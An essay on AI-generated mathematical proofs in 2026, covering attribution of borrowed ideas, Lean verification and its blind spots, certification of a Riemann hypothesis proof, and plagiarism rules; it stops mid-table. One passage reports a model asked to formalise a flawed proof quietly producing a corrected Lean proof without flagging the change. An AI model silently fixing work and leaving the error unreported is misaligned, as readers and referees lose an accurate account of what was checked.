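Leech and colleagues reported that the number theorist Frank Calegari called the partial result "a very strong intermediate result" that no one had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. Experts were surprised that the proof needed so little new theory. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told the magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Although OpenAI's manuscript contains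 a new sieve, a method for counting numbers by filtering out unwanted ones, it describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

Some of the techniques came from Dunn and Radziwiłł, who had developed them for a different problem in number theory. Dunn had not expected to see them used this way, according to Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. In that article, published within three weeks of the release, the head of Dunn's department praised Dunn's early-career decision to pursue an unusual line of research. This is a small example of how attribution helps a career, since nobody could have written the article without knowing whose techniques the model had used.

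Six weeks after the October release, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis, which implies the weaker statement proved in October. Mathematicians no longer need the weaker statement for its consequences, so much of the October proof's lasting value will come from its methods. To judge those methods, readers need to know which were new and where the others came from.

### Is a new combination a new idea?

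People also combine known ideas, and build careers on doing it well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recalls the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. One of Sauer's tricks is to replace a manifold, a space that looks flat close up, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. The trick appeared in a paper with Sabine Braun that Hannah Alpert extended. Sauer then found it in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", and called those solutions deeply creative. If Sauer's reuse of the trick counts as research, dismissing the model's reuse as copying would be inconsistent.

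The missed connections also show a weakness in how people do mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested that a famous problem can have a short solution because the people working on it share a mistaken belief, or because the solution needs tools from a field they do not know. He thought this should cause some discomfort, since it means that specialisation has kept mathematicians from finding good results. Both explanations apply to the unit-distance conjecture, because most people believed Erdős and few of those who worked on it knew about towers of number fields.

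Wood believes that the experts who read the AI's counterexample would have found one themselves if they had spent as much time looking. But they had no reason to get together and look. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented something fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

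Timothy Gowers proposed a way to measure how much a new combination adds, based on the shortest hint from which experts could reconstruct the proof. If the hint is k bits long and the experts then need time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. The formula includes 2^k because an expert without the hint could try every possible hint of that length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible hints, so there are about a million at 20 bits and about a trillion at 40.

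Gowers's first two hints for the unit-distance problem would be to look for a counterexample and then to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third hint, to try fields of increasing degree but keep the primes bounded. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short, because many of the ideas were in the literature and an expert would need only a prompt to look them up. The list would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2015 solution to a related Erdős problem, which used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to that problem.

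This measure helps explain how a proof can consist of known parts and still be hard to find. It also has limits, because a hint seems more obvious once people know it works. Gowers had never thought of disproving the conjecture, so even the one-bit hint to look for a counterexample carried a lot of information. Tsimerman likewise warned against calling a finished proof obvious. Both would have accepted the paper for a leading journal without hesitation.

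In May, Gowers bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled six months later. But models may still make different kinds of contributions than people do. Collas quotes research that found language models' ideas "disproportionately concentrated around bridge-like opportunities and synthesis methods" and narrower in range than those in human papers. If so, poor attribution is a bigger problem for AI-written proofs than for the average human paper, because a proof that relies more on joining earlier work has more sources to credit.

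### What readers lose

In *This is normal bad work* (2026), Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Authors should also improve the literature, for example by explaining an important idea more clearly than its inventor did. Huiberts thinks OpenAI's October manuscripts fail on attribution.

When authors don't distinguish borrowed ideas from new ones, readers can give a proof too much credit or too little. Someone new to number theory might think the model invented the towers of fields in the unit-distance disproof, although those go back to 1964. After learning this, the same reader might conclude that the model did nothing new, and overlook the decision to let the degree grow.

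OpenAI presents its mathematical results partly as evidence of what its systems can do. If a decisive step in a proof came from an earlier paper, the theorem is still true, but the proof is evidence that the model can find a connection, not that it can invent a method. Overstating a proof's novelty therefore misleads people about AI even when it does no harm to mathematics.

Missing sources also make it harder to extend a result. Someone who wants to adapt the unit-distance method has to know how many primes can split in a tower of fields. The paper by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna answers this question, but a reader who doesn't know of it might spend months working out a weaker answer. Victor Wang, another of the nine authors, thinks the reasoning trace suggests that the model used their work. He asked whether the three had imagined, while writing the paper, that an AI might use it for headline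 results with large financial consequences.

### Public knowledge and human understanding

András Juhász of the University of Oxford defends the value of AI-written results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). Some mathematicians want to reserve certain problems for people because they think the slow work of solving them builds understanding. Juhász replies that the goal is to enlarge public knowledge, not to give researchers a rewarding experience. He argues that nobody would accept cancer researchers refusing a cure from AI because they valued running the experiments. If mathematical problems matter to the public, he says, people who want to keep AI away from them must explain what the public gains.

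This is a strong argument against banning AI from a problem, but it does not justify leaving out sources, and Juhász says it does not excuse OpenAI's alleged failures of attribution. Juhász's case depends on the model producing a proof that people can read and check, so that others can study and generalise its techniques. They can do this more easily if they know where the techniques came from.

Collas takes the opposite position, arguing that theorems and proofs are only the "residue" of mathematical work and that its real product is human understanding, which each person has to rebuild. Machines can now produce the residue easily, but people still have to read a proof, relate it to what is already known and teach it, which may take years. On this view, a citation serves less to credit the cited author than to mark where understanding advanced. Collas writes that an argument without these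 markers "flattens the landscape" for those who come next.

Collas goes too far in claiming that a machine's proof adds nothing to what the field understands until someone works through it again. Mathematicians who learn only that a conjecture is false still know to stop trying to prove it. The follow-up papers do show people doing the work Collas describes, though sometimes in weeks rather than the years Collas estimates. Much of that speed depended on experts, such as Kun and Thom, who already knew the relevant literature. Collas's estimate may be more accurate for a proof whose sources nobody has identified.

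The computer scientist Scott Aaronson connects the two positions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but is confident that people who understood all the new ideas in them could do many new things, some of them practical. If so, the public gets the benefit Juhász wants through people understanding the results. Aaronson notes that people could instead leave both the understanding and its applications to AI. They would then need citations less as a guide to the mathematics, but the earlier authors would deserve just as much credit.

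### Worth, credit and the cost of repair

The sphere-packing bound would be equally strong with or without a reference to Cohn and Miller's 2016 paper. A missing source is a fault however important the theorem is, but it does not make the theorem less important. Crediting earlier work also does not take the theorem away from whoever completed it. Thom told OpenAI that "the last stone finishes the building", and accepted that those who place it usually get the credit for solving the problem. Thom objected to OpenAI playing down the earlier contributions in its announcement.

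Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, predicts in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) that customs of credit will change and that some of today's quarrels over recognition will come to seem peculiar. He tells students that the goal is understanding, not being first to prove something "by button pressing". If understanding is the goal, the case for treating priority as the main reward in mathematics may be weaker, but authors have just as much reason to say where their ideas came from.

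The work needed to repair a bibliography varies far more than these arguments imply. For sphere packing, somebody has to add a reference and a sentence explaining what Cohn and Miller had done. Repairing the unit-distance paper took nine mathematicians, including specialists in the number theory it used, though they also checked and simplified the proof. For the quantum proof that extends Henry Yuen's work, nobody can add a source unless a specialist in another field recognises the decisive step.

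## Who has checked the reasoning, and what does a computer check settle?

Anyone who wants to build on an AI-written proof needs to know who has checked it. Several independent computer programs have verified every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. More than half of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release came with no computer check, and mathematicians had barely begun to read them. Even a complete check establishes only the theorem as written in code. The paper may state a different theorem, and its argument may contain mistakes that the code does not.

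### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks a proof down to the basic rules of logic. People used to translate proofs for such programs by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that this took around 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing balls in three dimensions. In 2026 AI models began to do the same kind of work in days or weeks. Translation by AI is called autoformalisation.

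A Lean proof needs definitions, a statement and a proof term. In a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the definition is that n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The statement is that whenever m and n are even, so is m + n. The proof term works like a function. It takes a number a with a proof that m = a + a, and a number b with a proof that n = b + b, and returns the number a + b with a proof that m + n = (a + b) + (a + b).

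Lean treats every statement as a type, which describes what would count as a proof of it, and treats a proof as a term of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the term has the right type, which amounts to checking that every function in it is given the kind of object it accepts. The kernel rejects the proof if any step does not follow, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it, even if a language model found it by guessing.

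This logic is a form of type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in 1903 to rule out contradictory constructions such as the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. Most mathematicians learn set theory instead, but Hales cites a 1997 paper that shows how to translate arguments between the two systems, though translating in one direction requires some extra axioms about very large sets.

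Most definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with more than 700 contributors. It holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, so authors can usually find the standard results they need there.

An author can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without proof, and can also add new axioms. Both are easy to find because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, and ordinary proofs need only three standard axioms. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the ten main files of the August release have no gaps and add no axioms.

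The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, one that could let it accept a false proof. The usual remedy is to run the same proof through several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them.

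### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The twin prime conjecture says that for every number N there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is also prime. Someone translating it into Lean might write this:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) :=
  fun N => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The first line is the statement and the second is the proof. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The translator mistakenly wrote the arrow where ∧ should be. As written, the theorem is that for every N there is some p such that *if* p is larger than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof chooses p = 0, which is never larger than N, so the condition never applies and nothing remains to prove. The kernel correctly accepts this because the theorem in the code is true, but proving it establishes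 nothing about twin primes.

Other mistakes make a theorem impossible to prove, so somebody would notice them. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct and that Lean accepts as a statement, but it is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous because it could go unnoticed.

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a statistical learning project. The project included a theorem about a sequence of random quantities, which can be pictured as a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Each round's winnings must average zero, given everything known before the round. An earlier version of the Lean code also required the winnings themselves to be known before the round. Winnings that are known in advance and average zero must be zero, so the theorem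 applied only to a gambler who never won or lost anything. The developers later corrected the definition.

In a milder example from the October release, one manuscript requires a simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges, triangles and so on) to be two-dimensional, but the Lean version omits this condition. OpenAI says so in its notes on the code. Whether such an omission matters depends on the condition's role in the theorem. Dropping an assumption makes a theorem stronger, but if the theorem claims that an object with certain properties exists, dropping one of those properties makes it weaker.

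Qiu and colleagues collected 197 pairs of written and formal statements from 18 Lean projects and asked six models whether each pair matched. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 56% for answering "no match" every time. The reference answers depend partly on AI, since GPT-6 Astra proposed them and a person looked only at those it was unsure about.

Trying special cases exposes some of these mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes the instructions for an AI audit of formal statements, which suggest testing definitions this way. Such a test would have caught the mistake in the gambler example, because anyone who tried an ordinary coin-tossing game would have found that the theorem did not apply to it.

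The effort needed to check a statement depends on how much Mathlib already defines. OpenAI's October theorem on the zeros of the zeta function takes nine lines to state, and a number theorist can read them in minutes. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding that statement requires checking about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence that the statement isn't accidentally false, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the intended theorem.

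### The check of the Riemann hypothesis

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before Levent Alpöge released the proof found with Claude, so Alpöge could not have chosen a convenient wording. In that statement, every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes the point 1, where the function has no proper value.

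Eight days before the release, Buzzard listed four things to check about any AI-written Lean proof: that the formal statement matches the informal one, that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem, and that it does not exploit a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through the same four points when they certified the proof on 21 November.

The first was already settled, because experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement. For the second, dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof file. For the third, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the official statement, and two independent tools found that statement identical to the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code. The comparison matters because a library that large could redefine a familiar term deep in its code, and the final theorem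 would still look right.

For the last point, several checkers read the exported proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The checkers used an export instead of Alpöge's files because Lean files are programs, and a malicious one could in principle interfere with the machine that checks it.

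Rubinstein ran a separate check of five theorems on computers at the University of Waterloo. They include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas the theorems rest on and found no errors. Rubinstein used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run the process, but the kernels, not Claude, checked the proof, and anyone can repeat the work with the published scripts.

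On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, again written with Claude. One edition has about 76,000 lines, and another, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000. Rubinstein's team ran the shorter edition through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. They could not run the check in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT did and got the same result.

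Together these checks leave no practical doubt about the theorem, but they don't explain it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's draft guide reduces the argument for the zeta function to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so a reader who wants to know why they hold has to go to the Lean code.

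### When the written proof is wrong and the Lean proof is right

The Riemann proof had no accompanying paper that could differ from the code. Most AI-written results have both a paper and code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why the Lean check may not confirm that the paper is correct, although people naturally assume it does.

They took the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, which is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They then wrote a faulty proof using the wrong factorisation, p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, p(x) is 1 but this product is −1. They asked ChatGPT to turn the faulty proof into a Lean version that compiles, and it returned a correct Lean proof with the right factorisation. Someone who saw only the original text and the successful check could easily have concluded that the text was correct.

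The same thing can happen whenever a company rewards or instructs a model to produce code that compiles. If a step in the paper is false, the model has to find another way to make the code compile, and nothing requires it to report the change. The flaw may then remain in the paper because the model repaired it in the code.

Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found a difference in a lemma that solves an equation with a given smooth function F and bounds the first m derivatives of the solution. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, whereas the Lean proof uses m + 5. The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves of different frequencies k. In the paper, taking m derivatives multiplies a wave's size by about |k|^m, and solving the equation multiplies it by at most about |k|. Using m + 4 derivatives of F divides the size by |k|^(m+4),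 which leaves |k|^(−3), and in two dimensions such terms have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses |k|^(−4) instead, which requires one more derivative.

This difference looks harmless, because the paper's arithmetic is correct and a smooth function has as many derivatives as either version requires. In a second example, a bound on the effect of pressure, the Lean proof reaches a different inequality by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check confirms the final theorem, but that the paper's intermediate steps still need ordinary refereeing. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but anyone who uses the lemma from the paper is relying on a version that Lean did not check.

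They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so none can perfectly translate every possible text, but a specialist can still compare one paper with one file.

An audit posted on arXiv in August 2026 found and corrected a reversed condition in one of OpenAI's written proofs. Such an error may do little harm to someone who only wants the theorem, but it can mislead someone trying to adapt the method.

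*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify, a tool that uses language models to referee papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after the papers were revised, so the errors in this small group were typically in the written proofs rather than the results.

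### How far one model can check another

The same notes show that having another chatbot check a proof, as Liam Price does with solutions to Erdős problems, is a weak test. In one case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two important ways of choosing coordinates in representation theory coincide, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, ChatGPT and Codex found no errors in three more reviews, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof.

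In another case, twelve rounds of checks by Claude and OpenAI models found no error in an early proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. OSVerify found an error and suggested repairs for the three places it affected.

The twelve reviewers probably share blind spots, so the twelfth clean review adds much less evidence than the first. If each reviewer had even a 30% chance of spotting the error, independently of the others, the probability that all twelve would miss it would be about 1.4%, and their clean reviews would be strong evidence. OSVerify did better, but it too relies on language models, and a proof may still be wrong when OSVerify reports no errors. By contrast, a Lean kernel applies fixed rules, so an argument's persuasiveness does not affect the result.

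### What OpenAI published in October

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues write that, according to OpenAI, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%.

It is less clear how many of these results have Lean proofs. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), OpenAI's description of the repository puts the share at roughly 42% of "top-line results". Leech and colleagues read this as 42% of the 372 problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, and also counted 290 theorems with Lean code.

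| Reading | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| 42% of 372 problems | 156 |
| 42% of 722 manuscripts | 303 |
| 45% of 722 manuscripts | 325 |
| Buzzard's count of theorems with Lean code | 290 |
| Those that also state the paper's main theorem | 252 |

Anyone quoting 42% should say what it is a percentage of, because Buzzard's 290 is close to 42% of the manuscripts but nearly twice 42% of the problems. The figures can still be reconciled if "top-line results" means problems, since one problem may have several manuscripts and some of the Lean code covers only supporting results. OpenAI has also said it will keep adding formalisations, so counts from October and November may differ.

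The last row of the table matters more. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. One manuscript, for example, gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from section 5. A reader who sees that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume that the check covers much more than it does.

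That leaves about 252 theorems, or 35% of the manuscripts if each theorem comes from a different one, for which the code is at least meant to prove the paper's main result. Even for these, Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. Buzzard said in November that the necessary tests had still not been run systematically, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

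For the remaining manuscripts, readers depend on OpenAI's own screening. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". With so many failed attempts to screen out, even a low error rate could let through many wrong results. If the screening wrongly passed only 1% of some 3,600 failures, about 36 of the 372 published results would be wrong. The 1% is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published an error rate.

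Outsiders quickly began sorting the material. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) catalogued ideas from the manuscripts and recorded which results had Lean proofs and which depended on other results. The catalogue helps readers decide what to check first, but Xie did not compile any of the Lean code or certify any proof.

### Withdrawals, repairs and dependent results

Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

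The seventeen corrections among 722 manuscripts, a rate of 2.4%, cover only the errors people found in four days. OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven of the preprints it examined. If the October manuscripts resemble those eleven, most of their mistakes were still undiscovered. Both figures are consistent with most of the theorems being true.

The three withdrawals show how one error can spread. A more prominent case with the same risk is OpenAI's 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers. The problem is whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians showed in 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole-number solutions. The manuscript depends on two other new number theory results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech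 and colleagues wrote.

A specialist could read all 62 pages, find no mistake and still not know whether the theorem holds. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 95% chance of being correct, there would be about an 86% chance that all three were correct. New theorems by humans also depend on earlier work, but usually on papers that have been in use for years. Four other manuscripts in the release cite the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function. That theorem is safer to rely on because it has a Lean proof, a short statement and at least one outside replication.

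### Which prompts and reasoning records are public

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results. OpenAI also gave estimates of the computing effort and the number of problems attempted, which it had not disclosed in August. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That average is not representative of at least one result, the theorem on the zeta function, which did not come from the standard procedure.

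Even an accurate summary is much less useful than a reasoning trace. Summary writers already know how the proof ended and keep what seems relevant to that ending, so they tend to leave out abandoned attempts and passing mentions of other papers. Repeated mentions of a related paper led Google DeepMind's team to suspect an unacknowledged source for Erdős Problem 1089, and an accurate summary could have omitted those mentions.

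The loss is smaller for correctness. A reader can check a finished proof without knowing how the model found it, and a Lean proof can be checked with no history at all. But a trace can show that the model assumed a difficult step after failing to prove it, so a referee knows where to look first. For 362 of the 372 results, outsiders have neither the prompt nor a summary. They also cannot rerun the model, because OpenAI released the proofs without giving access to the system that produced them (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026).

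### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians have tested it, not because somebody has written down a formal proof. A mathematician explains the idea to colleagues, who look for holes in it. If it survives, referees read a draft, and later readers restate the argument, simplify it and use it elsewhere, and each use tests it again. Most published theorems attract little attention, and some turn out to be wrong, but the important ones are tested repeatedly.

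De Millo and his coauthors were criticizing the plan to prove computer programs correct by formal methods. They argued that such proofs would be so long and dull that nobody would discuss them, teach them or build on them, and that without this process there was little reason to believe them. They also pointed out that people begin with an informal idea of what a program should do, and that no formal method can check the step from that idea to a formal specification.

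A proof of 17 million lines is the kind they had in mind. No group of people will ever read it, but mathematicians have good reason to believe it. Defenders of formal checking reply that people can examine the checker instead of each proof. Its kernel is short, many people have studied it, and others have written competing versions. Every proof it has accepted or rejected has also tested it. The social process now applies to the tools and definitions that many proofs share, rather than to each proof.

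Events on the day of the Riemann release support this reply. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, a specialist, had already spent months studying the draft. As Torres recounts, Vakil posted an update some eight hours after the announcement, saying that readers had used AI models to find problems in the proof. The Lean community took a day to settle whether Alpöge's unreadable proof was correct, while months of expert reading had not settled that question for Masullo's readable one.

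De Millo and his coauthors were right about the specification, though. Turning an informal idea into a formal statement still takes human judgement, and the twin-prime and gambler examples went wrong at that step. De Millo's group was also right that a proof nobody discusses contributes little beyond its conclusion. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by looking forward to the work of explaining the proof's new ideas.

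### Who pays for checking

A company with a strong model can now translate a proof into Lean quickly. OpenAI took 17 hours to do this for Navier–Stokes, after a search that had cost millions of dollars. According to Hales, Anthropic's models produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Individual mathematicians can do it too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results.

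Much of the burden of checking then falls on other people. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, but his computer ran out of memory. He would not comment on the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers and universities supplied many of the computers. Sernau's shorter version reduced that burden, but it arrived five days after the release, when the main checks were over.

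Expert time is harder to supply than computers. Somebody who knows both Lean and the relevant field has to compare each formal statement with the written one. The work earns little credit, since the best outcome is a report that nothing is wrong. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven Lean specialists, warns that rushing to formalise everything is likely to do lasting damage. This fits the evidence on formal statements. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis was useful in November because people had taken the time to get it right, and later checkers could rely much less on a large library of hastily written definitions.

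OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI, which should help people understand the proofs, but it did not mention paying referees or the people who check formal statements. The company chose how many manuscripts to publish and when. It released them before the Lean work was complete, which got the results out sooner and left outsiders to find errors such as those that OSVerify caught.

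### Why physics is harder to check

In physics, a computer can check that a formula follows from a set of equations, but it cannot check that the equations describe nature or that a quantity in them means what the author says. Physicists therefore have no equivalent of a Lean certificate for a theory.

In late 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University published a paper in *Physics Letters B* and said that its main idea had come from GPT-5. In it he derives a mathematical condition for keeping changes to the basic equation of quantum mechanics consistent with relativity. Hsu had used AI models both to generate the work and to check it. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, then objected that the condition did not test what the paper needed it to.

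A Lean version could have established whether Hsu's condition follows from the starting equations, but it could not have settled Oppenheim's objection, which was about what the condition means. The twin-prime example has the same flaw, because it validly derives something other than what the author wanted. In mathematics, a specialist can look for that flaw in the formal statement alone, which for the Riemann hypothesis is a few lines long. In a physics paper, the flaw can occur at any equation, and neither a second AI model nor a journal's referees can rule it out by following fixed rules.

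## Is an omission made by an AI plagiarism or research misconduct?

Stephen Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI's use of earlier work pointed to research misconduct. In the United States, that is a formal charge. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026) notes that a university or funder that upholds the charge may end a researcher's grants, job or degree. In everyday use, plagiarism means presenting someone else's work as one's own. On the public evidence, the missing sphere-packing reference was a citation fault that does not amount to research misconduct, although OpenAI holds records that could change that judgement.

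### What the rules cover

Each US federal agency has its own misconduct regulation, based on a common government definition. The newest is from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and applies to allegations received since 1 January 2026. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. It defines plagiarism as the "appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit". Borrowing an argument without credit can therefore be plagiarism even if the author writes every sentence in new words.

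A finding of misconduct also requires three things:

- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The evidence makes the allegation more likely true than not.

HHS excludes from research misconduct honest error, differences of opinion, reuse of one's own work, and disputes over authorship or credit. Its regulation covers only biomedical and behavioural research that the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, has funded or been asked to fund.

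The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds mathematics, uses almost the same definition. But its regulation "does not cover matters that do not involve NSF", according to a letter from the NSF Office of Inspector General (2024). OpenAI's August announcement mentions no federal grant, so probably neither agency could act on Miller's complaint. Their definitions can still help test whether the same omission would be misconduct if a university mathematician had made it in federally funded work.

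The *European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity*, which the federation of academies ALLEA revised in 2023, also counts using other people's ideas without proper credit as plagiarism. Its definition does not mention intent, and the code is meant for both private and publicly funded research. It also lists hiding the use of AI in writing a publication as an unacceptable practice. It therefore fits a company's mathematics better than the American rules do, but it has force only where an institution or funder adopts it.

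Under the US definitions, publishing an invented citation in a mathematics paper may not be misconduct, even though leaving out a real source may be plagiarism. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases for HHS, issued guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. According to Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, a reference to a nonexistent paper may not count as fabrication, because HHS defines fabrication as making up data or results. It could count in a literature review, where the references are the data.

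### Applying the definition to sphere packing

Miller says OpenAI used, without credit, the idea of applying the Mellin transform to functions of the Cohn–Elkies type. HHS does not define "appropriation", but the word implies taking something. An author who reaches an idea independently has taken nothing, but still has a duty to cite.

An investigator would need OpenAI's training data to show that Astra took the idea from Cohn and Miller's 2016 paper, and even finding the paper there would not prove that the paper contributed to the step. The reasoning trace would be better evidence if it mentioned the paper where the Mellin transform first appears.

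Credit was missing when Miller read the documents in August, but that may have changed. A blogger at flyingpenguin later wrote in *ThanksNOTgiving* that OpenAI's paper cites Cohn and Miller's 2016 paper once, for a preliminary step. OpenAI may have added the reference in the updates it promised, or the blogger may have mistaken another of Miller's papers for the 2016 one. A citation for a preliminary step would still not tell readers that Cohn and Miller had applied this tool to the problem ten years earlier.

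OpenAI could argue that this is a credit dispute, which HHS excludes from its definition of plagiarism. But every plagiarism complaint is about credit, so an exclusion that broad would leave nothing in the definition. HHS's example is former collaborators who disagree about a joint project, and Miller never worked with OpenAI on this work. The argument over whose names belonged on the Navier–Stokes papers is closer to what the exclusion describes.

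It is also unclear whom Miller could accuse. Under the HHS regulation the accused must be an individual, which rules out both Astra and OpenAI. An investigator would have to find out which employee was in charge of the references in that chapter.

That person could not simply blame the model, at least under NSF's rules. Since 8 December 2025, NSF's definition has included misconduct committed "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI tools, according to Northern Kentucky University. In May 2026 Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern and David Resnik of the National Institutes of Health recommended that definitions of misconduct in general cover people who use AI. Hosseini pointed out that someone who does not check a model's output may not know that it contains plagiarism. Under NSF's new wording, an investigator would still have to prove that such a person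 was reckless, because someone unaware of the borrowing has not plagiarised knowingly.

Whether the omission is misconduct also depends on how far it departed from normal practice. HHS refers to the norms of researchers who receive its grants, but the norms of mathematicians make more sense here. Mathematicians often overlook an earlier use of a standard tool, and a referee or a colleague tells them about it. One such omission is hardly a significant departure. Announcing somebody else's published theorem as a discovery would be one, and leaving out the sources of important steps in paper after paper might be too.

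### The difference between careless and reckless

| State of mind | What it would mean in this case | Enough for misconduct under HHS rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Somebody left out the 2016 paper to make the step look new | Yes |
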